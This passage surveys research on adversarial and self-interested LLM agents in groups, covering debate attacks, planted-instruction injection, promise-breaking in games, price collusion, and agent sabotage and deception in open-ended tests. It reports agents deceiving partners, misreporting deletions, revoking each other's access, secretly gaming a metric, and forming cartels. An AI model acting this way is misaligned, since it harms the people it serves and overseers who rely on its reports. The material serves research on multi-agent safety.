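Self-anchored consensus is meant to let agents keep listening to one another. Lee and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They object that earlier methods rely on a leader or on agents' reports of their own confidence, both of which an adversary can manipulate. In their method, each agent trusts only its own assessment. The designer first chooses *F*, the maximum number of unreliable neighbours that any reliable agent might have. An agent's neighbours are the members it exchanges messages with directly.

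1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be correct.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores each answer it receives in the same way, without regard to how confident the sender says it is.
3. It looks at the answers that score below its own and discards the lowest *F* of them, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
4. It revises its answer after reading the remaining ones with their scores, then scores the new answer and returns to the second step.

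Suppose *F* is 1 and a clinic's agent scores its own answer 0.7. It receives three other answers and scores them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. It discards the answer it scored 0.2 and reconsiders its own in light of the other two. If all three had scored above 0.7, it would have kept them all.

Discarding messages can split the agents, so the method needs enough connections between them. For any two groups with no member in common, at least one agent in either group must have *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. Four clinics in a ring fail this test when *F* is 1. If A and B form one pair and C and D the other, each agent has only one neighbour in the opposite pair. If every agent discards that neighbour's message, the pairs lose contact and may choose different suppliers. When all four can write to each other, each agent has two neighbours in the opposite pair and still hears from one after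 discarding the other's message.

Under these conditions, Lee and colleagues show that filtering never leaves an agent without messages and that information can still spread from at least one agent to all the others. They also show that every answer a reliable agent keeps scores, by that agent's own assessment, at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from any reliable agent. Because this guarantee covers only scores, a false answer that scores well still passes the filter.

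On competition mathematics, four agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversaries. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 93% with the paper's method, but to 10% with a method that relies on reported confidence. With smaller models and one adversary, the paper's method improved the honest agents' accuracy on 500 mathematics problems, from 68% to about 71% for the stronger agents and from about 43% to between 55% and 60% for the weaker ones.

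These results are hard to reconcile with the 36.8% in Ju and colleagues' test, but the two adversaries were very different. Ju and colleagues' insider was built to convince its readers, while Lee and colleagues' adversaries repeated answers from a weaker model and claimed to be certain of them. Claiming certainty defeats a method that relies on such claims, but it doesn't make a wrong answer more convincing to a reader who checks it.

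The honest agents also differed in ability. GPT-5.6 Sol could solve all the competition problems alone, so it could recognise a wrong solution. A weaker agent may give a persuasive error a high score, or be so sure of its own mistake that it discards the correction, a failure that Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The method therefore protects agents best on the questions they need the least help with.

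### Learning whom to trust

A group that works together for a long time could judge its members by their record instead. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a score that starts at, say, 0.5. After the agents have answered a question, a coordinator combines their answers and gives more weight to those with higher scores. A judge then rates the result from −1 (misleading) to 1 (good) and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The system updates each score with the rule

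new score = old score × (1 + *η* × contribution × rating)

where *η* sets how fast scores change. If *η* is 0.2, an agent with a score of 0.5 that was responsible for half of a completely wrong answer drops to 0.45. An agent that had no influence on the answer keeps its score.

Unlike most defences, this one can work when adversaries are in the majority. The researchers tested groups of five small models, three of which were instructed to mislead. On school mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B agents, a coordinator given the agents' credibility scores was right 75.5% of the time, compared with 65% without them. The scores helped in nearly every combination of model, task and network.

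However, some of these adversaries switched to the right answer during the discussion, and a plain majority vote beat the credibility scores on school mathematics even though most members were supposed to be lying.

The method also depends heavily on its judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a much weaker judge, the accuracy of the Qwen agents on school mathematics fell by 54%. Credibility scores failed to help on a programming test, where the judge often misjudged the answers. A group with a trusted coordinator and a capable judge has a supervisor, and the researchers concede that if a model is strong enough to judge the answers, giving it the question directly might work better.

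The scores are also reliable only if an agent's past behaviour predicts its next answer. An agent can earn trust on easy questions and then lie on an important one.

### Several liars and one decision-maker

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also kept a supervisor in *MADBench*. Five agents debated for one round, and then an orchestrator made the final decision. The researchers instructed some of the agents to argue for wrong answers and counted how many of the system's previously correct answers became wrong.

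With GPT-4o, a single adversary reversed 14.8% of the correct answers. Two adversaries pushing the same wrong answer reversed 17.0%, and three reversed 28.3%. Three that each chose their own wrong answer reversed only 11.3%, and three that told different members different things reversed only 5.7%. Telling members different things split support among several wrong answers and made the right one look stronger, although in the classical theory this kind of lie prevents three generals from reaching agreement.

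At most 3.3% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one, so the colluders did much of their damage by influencing the orchestrator. In one case, the agents were asked which film had earned the most worldwide. Three colluders named *Avengers: Endgame*, and the two honest agents, which had correctly named *Avatar*, became unsure. The orchestrator chose *Endgame*, citing the agreement of the three.

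Stronger models resisted better. Three colluders reversed 6.9% of correct answers with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. The samples are small (28.3% is 15 of 53 questions, and 3.3% is two of 61), but the difference between those two rates is large enough to matter.

This is a much smaller effect than the fall from 69% to 25%. The orchestrator may have helped by weighing the evidence, and the agents could look up documents on some of the questions, but the adversaries' skill probably mattered more. In Ju and colleagues' debates, an insider that was only prompted reduced the group's correct answers by about one in nine, close to the effect of one adversary on GPT-4o. Their skilled insider was tested only against open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so we don't know how a model like GPT-6 Astra would fare against it.

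Liu and colleagues also studied agents' actions, and found that discussion often led to worse ones. In one test, the task was to update an address, but an instruction planted in a file led the agents to an unrelated bill. A single agent read the bill and changed only the address. In a group of five agents, none of them an adversary, two first proposed paying the bill. After one round of discussion all five proposed it, and the orchestrator sent the money. On office tasks of this kind, planted instructions did more harm to the group than to a single agent in 11 of 12 comparisons.

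The orchestrator is itself a weak point. When the researchers compromised it instead of the debaters, the attack succeeded every time.

### Adding a different model

Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a designer may want to include a different model. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of doing so in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*. They replaced one of three copies of a model with a different model, which was either honest or instructed to argue for a wrong answer. The table gives the accuracy of the original model's honest copies after five rounds. The larger models worked on hard mathematics and the smallest on school mathematics.

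| Original model and newcomer | No newcomer | Honest newcomer | Hostile newcomer | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B and gpt-oss-120B | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120B | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% | 96% |
| Llama 1B and Gemma 2B | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% | 34% |

The last column is the break-even risk, calculated from the other columns as gain/(gain + loss). Adding the newcomer raises expected accuracy if the chance that it is hostile is below this value. For Llama 3.1-70B, the possible gain is 29.3 points and the possible loss is 20.0, so the break-even risk is 29.3/49.3, or 59%.

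Nilayam and colleagues give different break-even figures of 98%, 88% and 77%, because they look only at the share of changed answers that ended up wrong. For Llama 3.1-70B, a hostile newcomer raised that share only from 89% to 90%. But the agents changed their answers far more often, and changes to a wrong answer rose from 11% to 40% of all answers in the first revision. Final accuracy reflects this damage, so it is a better guide to whether a stranger is worth admitting.

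The researchers also tested whether a different model can protect a group that already contains an adversary. They counted how often at least one honest agent ended with a wrong answer on questions that all the honest agents had initially answered correctly.

| Agents and task | All honest | One adversary | One adversary, and one honest copy replaced by gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
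| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

Replacing one honest Llama agent with gpt-oss-120B helped in all three settings, but the rate in the last column covers both honest agents, including the replacement. If gpt-oss-120B rarely abandons a right answer, that rate falls even if the remaining Llama agent is as easy to mislead as before. gpt-oss-120B was also better at math than Llama 3.1-70B, so the benefit may come more from its ability than from its being a different model. A comparison with an equally strong copy of the original model would separate these two effects.

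## Experiments on promises and reputation among self-interested agents

The adversaries in those debates had instructions to mislead the group. An agent with no such instructions may still mislead its partners if its principal gains by it. Researchers test this with games in which each agent announces what it will do and then chooses privately. Every agent knows the payoffs, and breaking an announcement carries no penalty beyond its effect on them. The researchers can therefore calculate how much an agent gained by breaking its promise and which agents lost by it.

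In the public-goods game, for example, five agents each have 5 tokens. Each agent can put any number of them into a shared pool and keep the rest. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and splits it equally among the five agents. Suppose all five promise to give everything.

| Who keeps the promise | Payoff for giving 5 | Payoff for giving nothing | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 7.50 | – | 37.50 |
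| Four | 6.00 | 11.00 | 35.00 |
| Nobody | – | 5.00 | 25.00 |

An agent gets back only 0.30 for each token it puts into the pool, so a purely self-interested agent gives nothing, whatever the others do. If only one agent breaks its promise, it gains 3.50 and the other four lose 1.50 each.

### Promises assigned by the researchers

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six games, including this one, in groups of three to five. The prompt gave the model the rules, an announcement it had supposedly made and the other agents' announcements, and the model then chose an action. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

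Many of these broken promises hurt nobody. In one game, five fishing boats share a lake that collapses if they catch more than 15 fish in total. If the other four boats announce 3 fish each and the model is assigned to announce 5, keeping its word makes the lake collapse and everyone gets nothing. If it catches 3 instead, everyone gets 3. Models broke their word 73% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38% of the time when they could gain at the group's expense.

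These categories assume that every other agent keeps its promise. If two agents promise to do an unpleasant job that needs only one of them, either can drop out harmlessly, but if both do, nobody does the job and everyone loses.

A separate model rated the explanations that the nine models gave for 20,428 broken promises. For most of the nine models, the majority of explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly maximising their payoffs without reflection, not deceiving on purpose. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model may have left out something that influenced its choice. Either way, a manager who reads such explanations would miss most of the broken promises.

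The main objection is that the models did not make these promises themselves. The researchers assigned every possible combination of announcements, including many that a sensible agent would never choose, and told the models to maximise their own payout. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. But an agent that writes its own announcement could promise only what it intends to do.

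### Promises the agents made themselves

A follow-up by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *When Agents Lie*, tests this objection. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action. Afterwards, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each other.

Averaged over three models and six games, agents broke 49% of the promises they chose to make. The models and set-up differed from those in the earlier study, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The rate also varied widely by game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in a game where the group's reward depended on the member who worked least, but broke 62% in a game where one agent had to volunteer for the others' benefit.

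In the cases with the most broken promises, the agent had already planned over 90% of the breaches, privately writing down one action to announce and another to take. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

Over ten rounds, some agents became more honest without becoming more cooperative. The table shows this for the public-goods game. Its figures for the average number of tokens given are calculated from the payoffs.

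| Model | Promises broken, first round | Last round | Tokens given out of 5, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 90% | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The GPT-5.2 agents learned to announce truthfully that they would give almost nothing, while the Claude agents became more honest and more generous. A test that only counted broken promises would miss this difference.

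It would also misjudge Llama in a game where five diners split a restaurant bill. Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish but then ordered the cheap one, and each earned 3.00 a round. GPT-5.2 agents broke their promises about as often, but they ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00 each.

In groups that mixed models, the problem was instead that one model could earn far less than another. When one Llama agent was grouped with four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 a round while they earned 2.62 each, and the gap persisted for all ten rounds. Shi and colleagues think that Llama took the others' announcements as commitments, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treated announcements as non-binding. However, when two Llama agents were grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned more, 4.38 against 1.53, which this explanation does not predict. A designer therefore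 has to test the particular mix of models to find out which ones will earn less.

### A false cooperator in the stag hunt

In the public-goods game, an agent gains by breaking its promise even if everyone else keeps theirs. In a stag hunt, an agent doesn't gain by breaking its promise when everyone else keeps theirs, so a false promise there is harder to explain by self-interest and more likely to come from a Byzantine agent.

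*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) reports 720 trials of a four-player stag hunt with models from six families. In each of five rounds, every agent broadcasts one word and then hunts stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10. An agent that hunts hare always gets 3, and an agent that hunts stag gets 0 if anyone else hunts hare.

In the main groups, all four agents hunted stag in 77% of rounds when there was no adversary. The researchers then had one agent always say "stag" but hunt hare. The other agents' reasoning showed that they noticed this by the next round. The share of them hunting stag fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second and 38% in the last.

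The group could not recover under these rules, because one hare hunter makes the top payoff impossible. How much the honest agents lost depended on whether they kept hunting stag. Mixtral and DeepSeek agents usually switched to hare permanently and earned 2.42 a round, about what an agent gets by hunting stag once and hare four times. Qwen and Llama agents often continued with stag and earned only 0.45.

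In another condition, the adversary lied less consistently, hunting hare only half the time. The three honest agents would have averaged 5 a round each if they had always hunted stag. Instead, their cooperation fell from 97% to 48% and they averaged 2.37, less than the 3 they would have earned by always hunting hare.

GPT-4o switched to hare for good in every four-player trial, but in fewer than half of the trials with five or six players. This casts doubt on El Mir and colleagues' description of giving up and persisting as stable traits of particular model families.

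Agents also cooperated less when they knew that some messages were hidden from them. When the prompt told agents that they could see only their two neighbours' messages, all four hunted stag in 5% of rounds. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling the agents, all four did so in 100% of rounds. But the second prompt also left out the number of players, and using that prompt raised cooperation from 70% to 100% even when no messages were hidden. The wording explains some of the difference, but the experiment does not show how much.

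### When partners can shun a liar

Whether talk helps honest agents depends partly on what they can do to a liar. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) compared play with and without messages in two games. Copies of the small model Gemma-3-12B played in a neutral, benevolent or deceptive role.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of agents played 30 rounds without knowing when the game would end. One action in ten flipped at random, so an honest agent sometimes seemed to cheat. Messages let neutral agents explain such accidents. After both players had defected, a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation rose from 9% without messages to 22% with them.

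The deceptive agents used messages to reassure their partners while cheating them, and broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. Their partners withdrew cooperation in response. A deceptive agent earned 1.69 a round against a neutral partner, less than the 2.33 each agent earned when both were neutral.

Deception was much more advantageous in a four-player game about a shared orchard. Each agent either harvests apples for itself or cleans up pollution that would otherwise ruin the crop for everyone. The table shows the average payoffs per round for one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones.

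| | Deceptive agent | Each benevolent agent | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without messages | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| With messages | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |

In 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceptive agent had promised to clean, and the other agents did more of the cleaning. They could not exclude the liar from the benefits of a clean orchard, and if they stopped cleaning, they would lose their own apples too. The group's total payoff rose because the orchard was cleaner, so a designer who measured only that total would count the deception as an improvement.

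Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that talk amplifies whatever disposition an agent already has. They set those dispositions by prompting a single small model, so the result may not carry over to agents whose dispositions come from training. The two games also differ in the number of players and in who can read the messages. Letting the orchard's cleaners exclude a harvester would be a stronger test of the explanation, because it would show whether agents still gained from deception.

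### Four arrangements compared

Excluding a liar is one way to replace a supervisor's enforcement. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several others in the same four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game. They used six models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and told each agent to maximise its own points.

In the table, a score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

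| Arrangement | Supervisor's job it replaces | Score with all six models | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | Enforcing commitments | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation: new partners, with a record of each one's recent actions | Enforcing commitments | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Reputation with a record that also covers past partners' histories | Enforcing commitments | 0.23 | Not measured |
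| Mediation | Deciding disputes and enforcing commitments | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Enforcing commitments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support cooperation in equilibrium. The theorem covers any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough probability of another round. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, and the large differences in the table show that the theorem does little to predict what agents will actually do.

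All of these arrangements still require someone to check claims. The experiment's software recorded every action correctly and showed the record to the agents. In a deployed system, somebody has to establish what each agent did before a partner can retaliate or a contract can take effect.

Repeated interaction is the simplest mechanism to set up, but an adversary can exploit it by behaving well until the stakes are high enough, then cheating once and leaving. The forgiveness that helped the neutral Gemma agents can also help an adversary pass off deliberate cheating as an accident.

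The scores after selection are encouraging, but the simulation chose among only six ready-made models, none of them built to exploit the others. Tewolde says in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that tests against deceptive and exploitative opponents are still under way. He also cautions that the ranking applies only to these versions of each arrangement, and that a different kind of reputation system might do better.

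### Contracts and mediators

A contract enforces a promise by changing the payoffs. Suppose the four clinics had agreed that any clinic abandoning the joint order would pay each of the others €500. The clinic with the €7 offer would save €250 by leaving but owe €1,500, so it would stay. The clinics would have to sign the contract before the offer arrived, because a clinic that already had a better price would have no reason to sign.

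In the experiment, each agent proposed a contract and the group voted on them. One well-designed contract was often enough to get everyone to cooperate, even if some of the models could not have written it. But the software made the payments automatically. Clinics would need a bank or a court to collect the €1,500, so the most important part of the exchange would still depend on a supervisor.

An adversary could propose terms that favour itself and rely on weaker agents to approve them. The results suggest that agents already differ in how well they protect their interests. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. In these games, an agent can score above 1 only by leaving its partners worse off. Contracts could also help sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense.

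Mediation lets an agent hand its decision to a program whose rules everyone can read. In the effort game, Susan and Roberto each got 7 if both worked hard, 6 if both slacked, and 8 for slacking while the other worked. Suppose a mediator works hard for both players if both delegate to it, but slacks for a player who delegates alone. If Roberto delegates, Susan gets 7 by delegating too and at most 6 by refusing. Delegating is also safe for her if Roberto refuses, because the mediator then slacks for her and he can't take advantage of her work.

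The agents designed the mediator themselves and voted on which version to use. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not always delegate to it, which explains why mediation did worse than contracts before selection.

A public program is easier to inspect than a purchasing officer's judgement, but it is still a trusted third party. An adversary that takes over the mediator controls the actions of everyone who delegated to it. In *MADBench*, a compromised orchestrator similarly misled the whole system every time.

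### Reputation and gossip

Tewolde and colleagues found that agents made poor use of their partners' reputations. The agents rightly defected against 80–100% of partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. An adversary that cheats can therefore gain by returning under a new name.

The score was lower for the fuller record, so more information did not help. Tewolde suggests that agents may have struggled because they had no shared norm for judging each other's histories. For example, defecting against a known cheat may deserve praise or blame, depending on the norm.

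*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ALIGN, a system in which agents maintain each other's reputations through gossip. In its main game, a donor can accept a loss to give a recipient a larger benefit. The same two agents never meet twice, so the recipient can't repay the donor. Instead, it sends the whole group a message that reports what the donor did and judges it, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

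If the group helps only agents with a clean record, a donor that refuses to give saves the cost now but loses help later. Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the game has no fixed end and

γ ≥ *c*/*b*

where *c* is the cost of giving, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and γ is how much an agent values a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. If a gift costs 1 and is worth 2, agents must value the next round at least half as much as this one.

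Across eight models, donors gave on average 6% of the time without gossip and 86% with it. Every model gave more with gossip, at rates from 60% to 100%. When the agents knew which round would be the last, reasoning models mostly stopped giving even with gossip, as the theory predicts.

These results look far better than those from reputation scores in *CoopEval*, but the two experiments used different games, and each ALIGN group consisted of copies of one model. The words in the messages seem to help, since cooperation dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1 and did not tell agents which meant "good". Messages in plain language also leave a human-readable record of why the group shunned an agent.

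Gossip helps with checking as well as enforcement, because the recipient reports what it saw, but the recipient may lie. The researchers tested this with two colluders that never gave, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the colluders, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping agents that had cheated them.

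Two liars are a mild test, however. Only one agent witnesses each donor's action, so no other agent can confirm or refute that agent's report. A larger ring of colluders could give its members many good reviews before an honest agent met any of them. A recipient could also extort more from a donor by threatening it with false criticism.

Having software keep the record would prevent false reviews. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) tried this in a game where agents build industry and armies while using up a shared biosphere. Agents announced whom they would attack, and some misled their neighbours without being given permission to lie. Explicit permission mainly increased bluffs and diversions rather than surprise attacks on neighbours. The biosphere lasted longer when agents could see how often their neighbours' past announcements had been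 true, and also when they could see how much of the biosphere remained.

### Punishment by peers

Agents that share a resource may be unable to shut out a cheat, as the orchard game showed, but they can penalize it. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues studied agents that fish from a common stock. The agents vote on a rule for how much to catch and enforce it themselves. Each agent sees what a few randomly chosen peers did and can penalize one of them by giving up some of its own payoff.

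The agents did not know the payoff formula and had to learn from results, which makes the test harder than the promise games. Gupta and colleagues report that punishment and learning from successful peers can produce cooperation in groups based on different models, though some models sustain it much better than others.

Punishment must be frequent or severe enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. In a simpler version of the game with rule-based agents, each agent picks one peer at random, so on average one other agent picks a given cheater in each round. If agents inspect half of the peers they pick and fine half of the violators they find, a fine of 6 fish takes an average of 1.5 fish a round from a cheater, who therefore still gains by catching 2 extra fish. More inspections would fix this, but they create another public-goods problem. The whole group benefits from punishment while only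 the punisher gives something up, so each agent would prefer to leave it to someone else.

An adversary could also use fines against honest agents. The language-model agents decide for themselves whom to punish, and no software checks whether the target broke the rule. Under the game's basic rules, an agent whose wealth falls below zero starves and drops out. A rich adversary could therefore fine a poorer rival until it starved, even if that rival had never caught too many fish.

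## Open-ended tests of many agents in one environment

Open-ended tests drop most of the limits of the promise games, in which researchers fixed the payoffs and decided when each agent could speak. Several agents share a town, a code repository or a chat server for hours or weeks, and can use tools to change it. They can find their own ways to divide work, make rules and settle conflicts, so these tests can reveal behaviour that researchers didn't think to build into a game.

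Open-ended tests give researchers less control. Researchers usually can't calculate what an agent gained from a lie, because nobody set the payoffs. Long runs are expensive, so there are often few of them, and two runs with the same rules can go very differently. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reviews real incidents in which agents coordinated without permission. In a test, researchers at least choose the starting conditions and keep the logs.

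### Many copies of one model

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a series of such experiments with its Claude models. In one, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects without anyone assigning the work. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which flaws were real and new.

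Agents based on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way, using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. But about half of the group's findings were in code the independent agents weren't told to search, and in the core code the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the methods complement each other. The group's agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

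Agents building one program together cannot ignore each other's mistakes the way agents searching for flaws can. In a second experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game. Agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed many conflicting changes, then abandoned them. Those based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only agents based on Sonnet 5 worked in shared files and still had a high rate of accepted changes. Assigning roles or naming one agent as chief executive made little difference. Every game was bad, even when the group had a high rate of accepted changes.

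Copies of a model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents that shared a job queue with limited capacity flooded it. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents all defected together.

### Sellers that match prices

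Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell goods with the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. A shared price suggests collusion only if it stays well above cost, because identical sellers in open competition would also end up at one price, close to cost. If sellers can keep prices high by reading the public list, the main effect of closing the private channel is to remove the written agreement that an investigator could have read.

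In a simulated market described in *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, models from every major developer, not just Claude, used an optional chat channel to form cartels without being prompted to collude.

### A lying scout and a hidden fact

Two further experiments tested whether agents believe the right messages. In the first, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts sent it reports that partly overlapped, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The listener had no warning that a scout might be unreliable, but it could notice when one report contradicted the others.

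Newer models were better at discounting the lying scout's reports. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. This liar was fairly easy to catch because it worked alone, followed a script and contradicted honest scouts. By contrast, the skilled insider in Ju and colleagues' debates argued for its answers, and listeners had no independent reports to check them against.

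The second experiment used what psychologists call a hidden profile. Suppose all four clinics know three facts in Alder's favour, but each also holds one private fact, and together the private facts make Birch the better choice. The group succeeds only if its members share their private facts and the others give them enough weight. Groups of four agents discussed decisions like this, such as whom to hire, and then voted between two options. Each model completed the task 400 times.

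| Who decides | Correct choice |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | Near 100% |
| Four Mythos 5 agents | About 85% |
| Four agents of any other model tested | 17–36% |

A correct choice required at least three of the four votes. Agents voting at random would reach that 31% of the time, so most models gained little or nothing from their discussions. The scores don't show whether agents didn't share their private facts or shared them and were ignored, and these two failures need different fixes.

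### Can one setting fix both failures?

Anthropic argues that making agents more or less trusting overall could not fix both problems. A more sceptical agent would resist the lying scout but also dismiss the colleague who holds the decisive fact, while a more open agent would listen to both. People manage better because their trust depends on the circumstances, and institutions help them adjust it. Courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and people who lie risk their reputation. Anthropic says agents have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

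The logic is sound, and the defence that Ju and colleagues trained into their agents illustrates the danger, since it may have taught them to resist any persistent dissenter. But the experiments do not demonstrate the trade-off, because nobody made one model more or less sceptical and reran both tests. If models differed only in how trusting they were, the model best at resisting the liar should have done badly on hidden profiles, yet Mythos 5 did well on both. It seems to have been better at working out which messages to believe.

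Better judgement may therefore reduce the need for institutions when the messages contain enough evidence to expose a lie, but it helps much less with claims that no other agent can contradict.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Institutions also settle conflicts in which everyone is telling the truth. To see what agents do without institutions, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

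With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, revoked each other's access and disguised their own activity. Each run ended when one agent locked the others out, all but one gave up, the agents agreed to a truce, or time ran out with the conflict unresolved. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in a lockout or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

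That figure describes only how the runs ended. In some Mythos runs, an agent first won by force and later restored the others' access. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly and are not necessarily better coordinated. The agents in each run were also copies of one model, and copies may understand each other more easily than agents from different companies would.

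In many truces, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide, so they were again relying on a supervisor. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead invented a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. But the agent working in the programming language Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral and still favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to be seen "metric shopping". Someone who read only the agents' messages would see a fair contest and a willing agreement.

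### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents with lasting memories, email accounts and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Six agents, four based on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, talked to people and each other on two Discord chat servers. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail. The paper describes 11 main cases and another five in which the agents withstood the intended attack. It does not estimate failure rates, because its purpose was to show that weaknesses exist, which requires only one example.

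In one case, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with a thought and a question. The exchange had no rule for when to stop, and it continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In that time, the agents also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had requested.

Other agents cooperated usefully. Doug taught Mira to download research papers, and when his instructions failed on her machine, she kept reporting what had gone wrong until they found a method that worked. Doug also warned Mira that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to both of them. Mira had already complied, but agreed to be stricter in future. Sharing warnings like this is a simple form of reputation, and the agents started doing it without being told to.

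The same kind of sharing can spread lies and harmful rules. A researcher posing as Ash's owner made up an accusation against a named person, and Ash emailed it to its contacts. In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" in a document the researcher could edit. After the researcher added harmful rules, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, and it shared the document with one of them without being asked.

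Agents could reach a correct decision through a bad check. When an email claimed that a thief had taken over their owner's Discord account, the agents Doug and Mira both rejected the claim. They asked that same account to confirm it was genuine, and each took the other's agreement as support. The owner did control the account, but a thief would have passed this check too.

The agents' own reports were also unreliable. Ash said it had deleted a secret email that was still in the mailbox. A manager who relied on such a report would be wrong about what happened as well as why. However, people prompted most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run, so the study is better evidence about agents under pressure from people than about groups left to themselves.

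### Five towns for fifteen days

Akkil and colleagues left their agents alone for longer. Each of their five simulated towns had ten agents, more than 40 places and over 120 tools. Agents needed energy to survive and could pass laws with 70% of the vote. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, but the tools for stealing, punching and burning buildings still worked. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The table combines crime counts from the company's report with the paper's figures for survival and deception.

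| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 12 |

The researchers ran each town several times and found the same broad pattern, but these figures come from one representative run of each.

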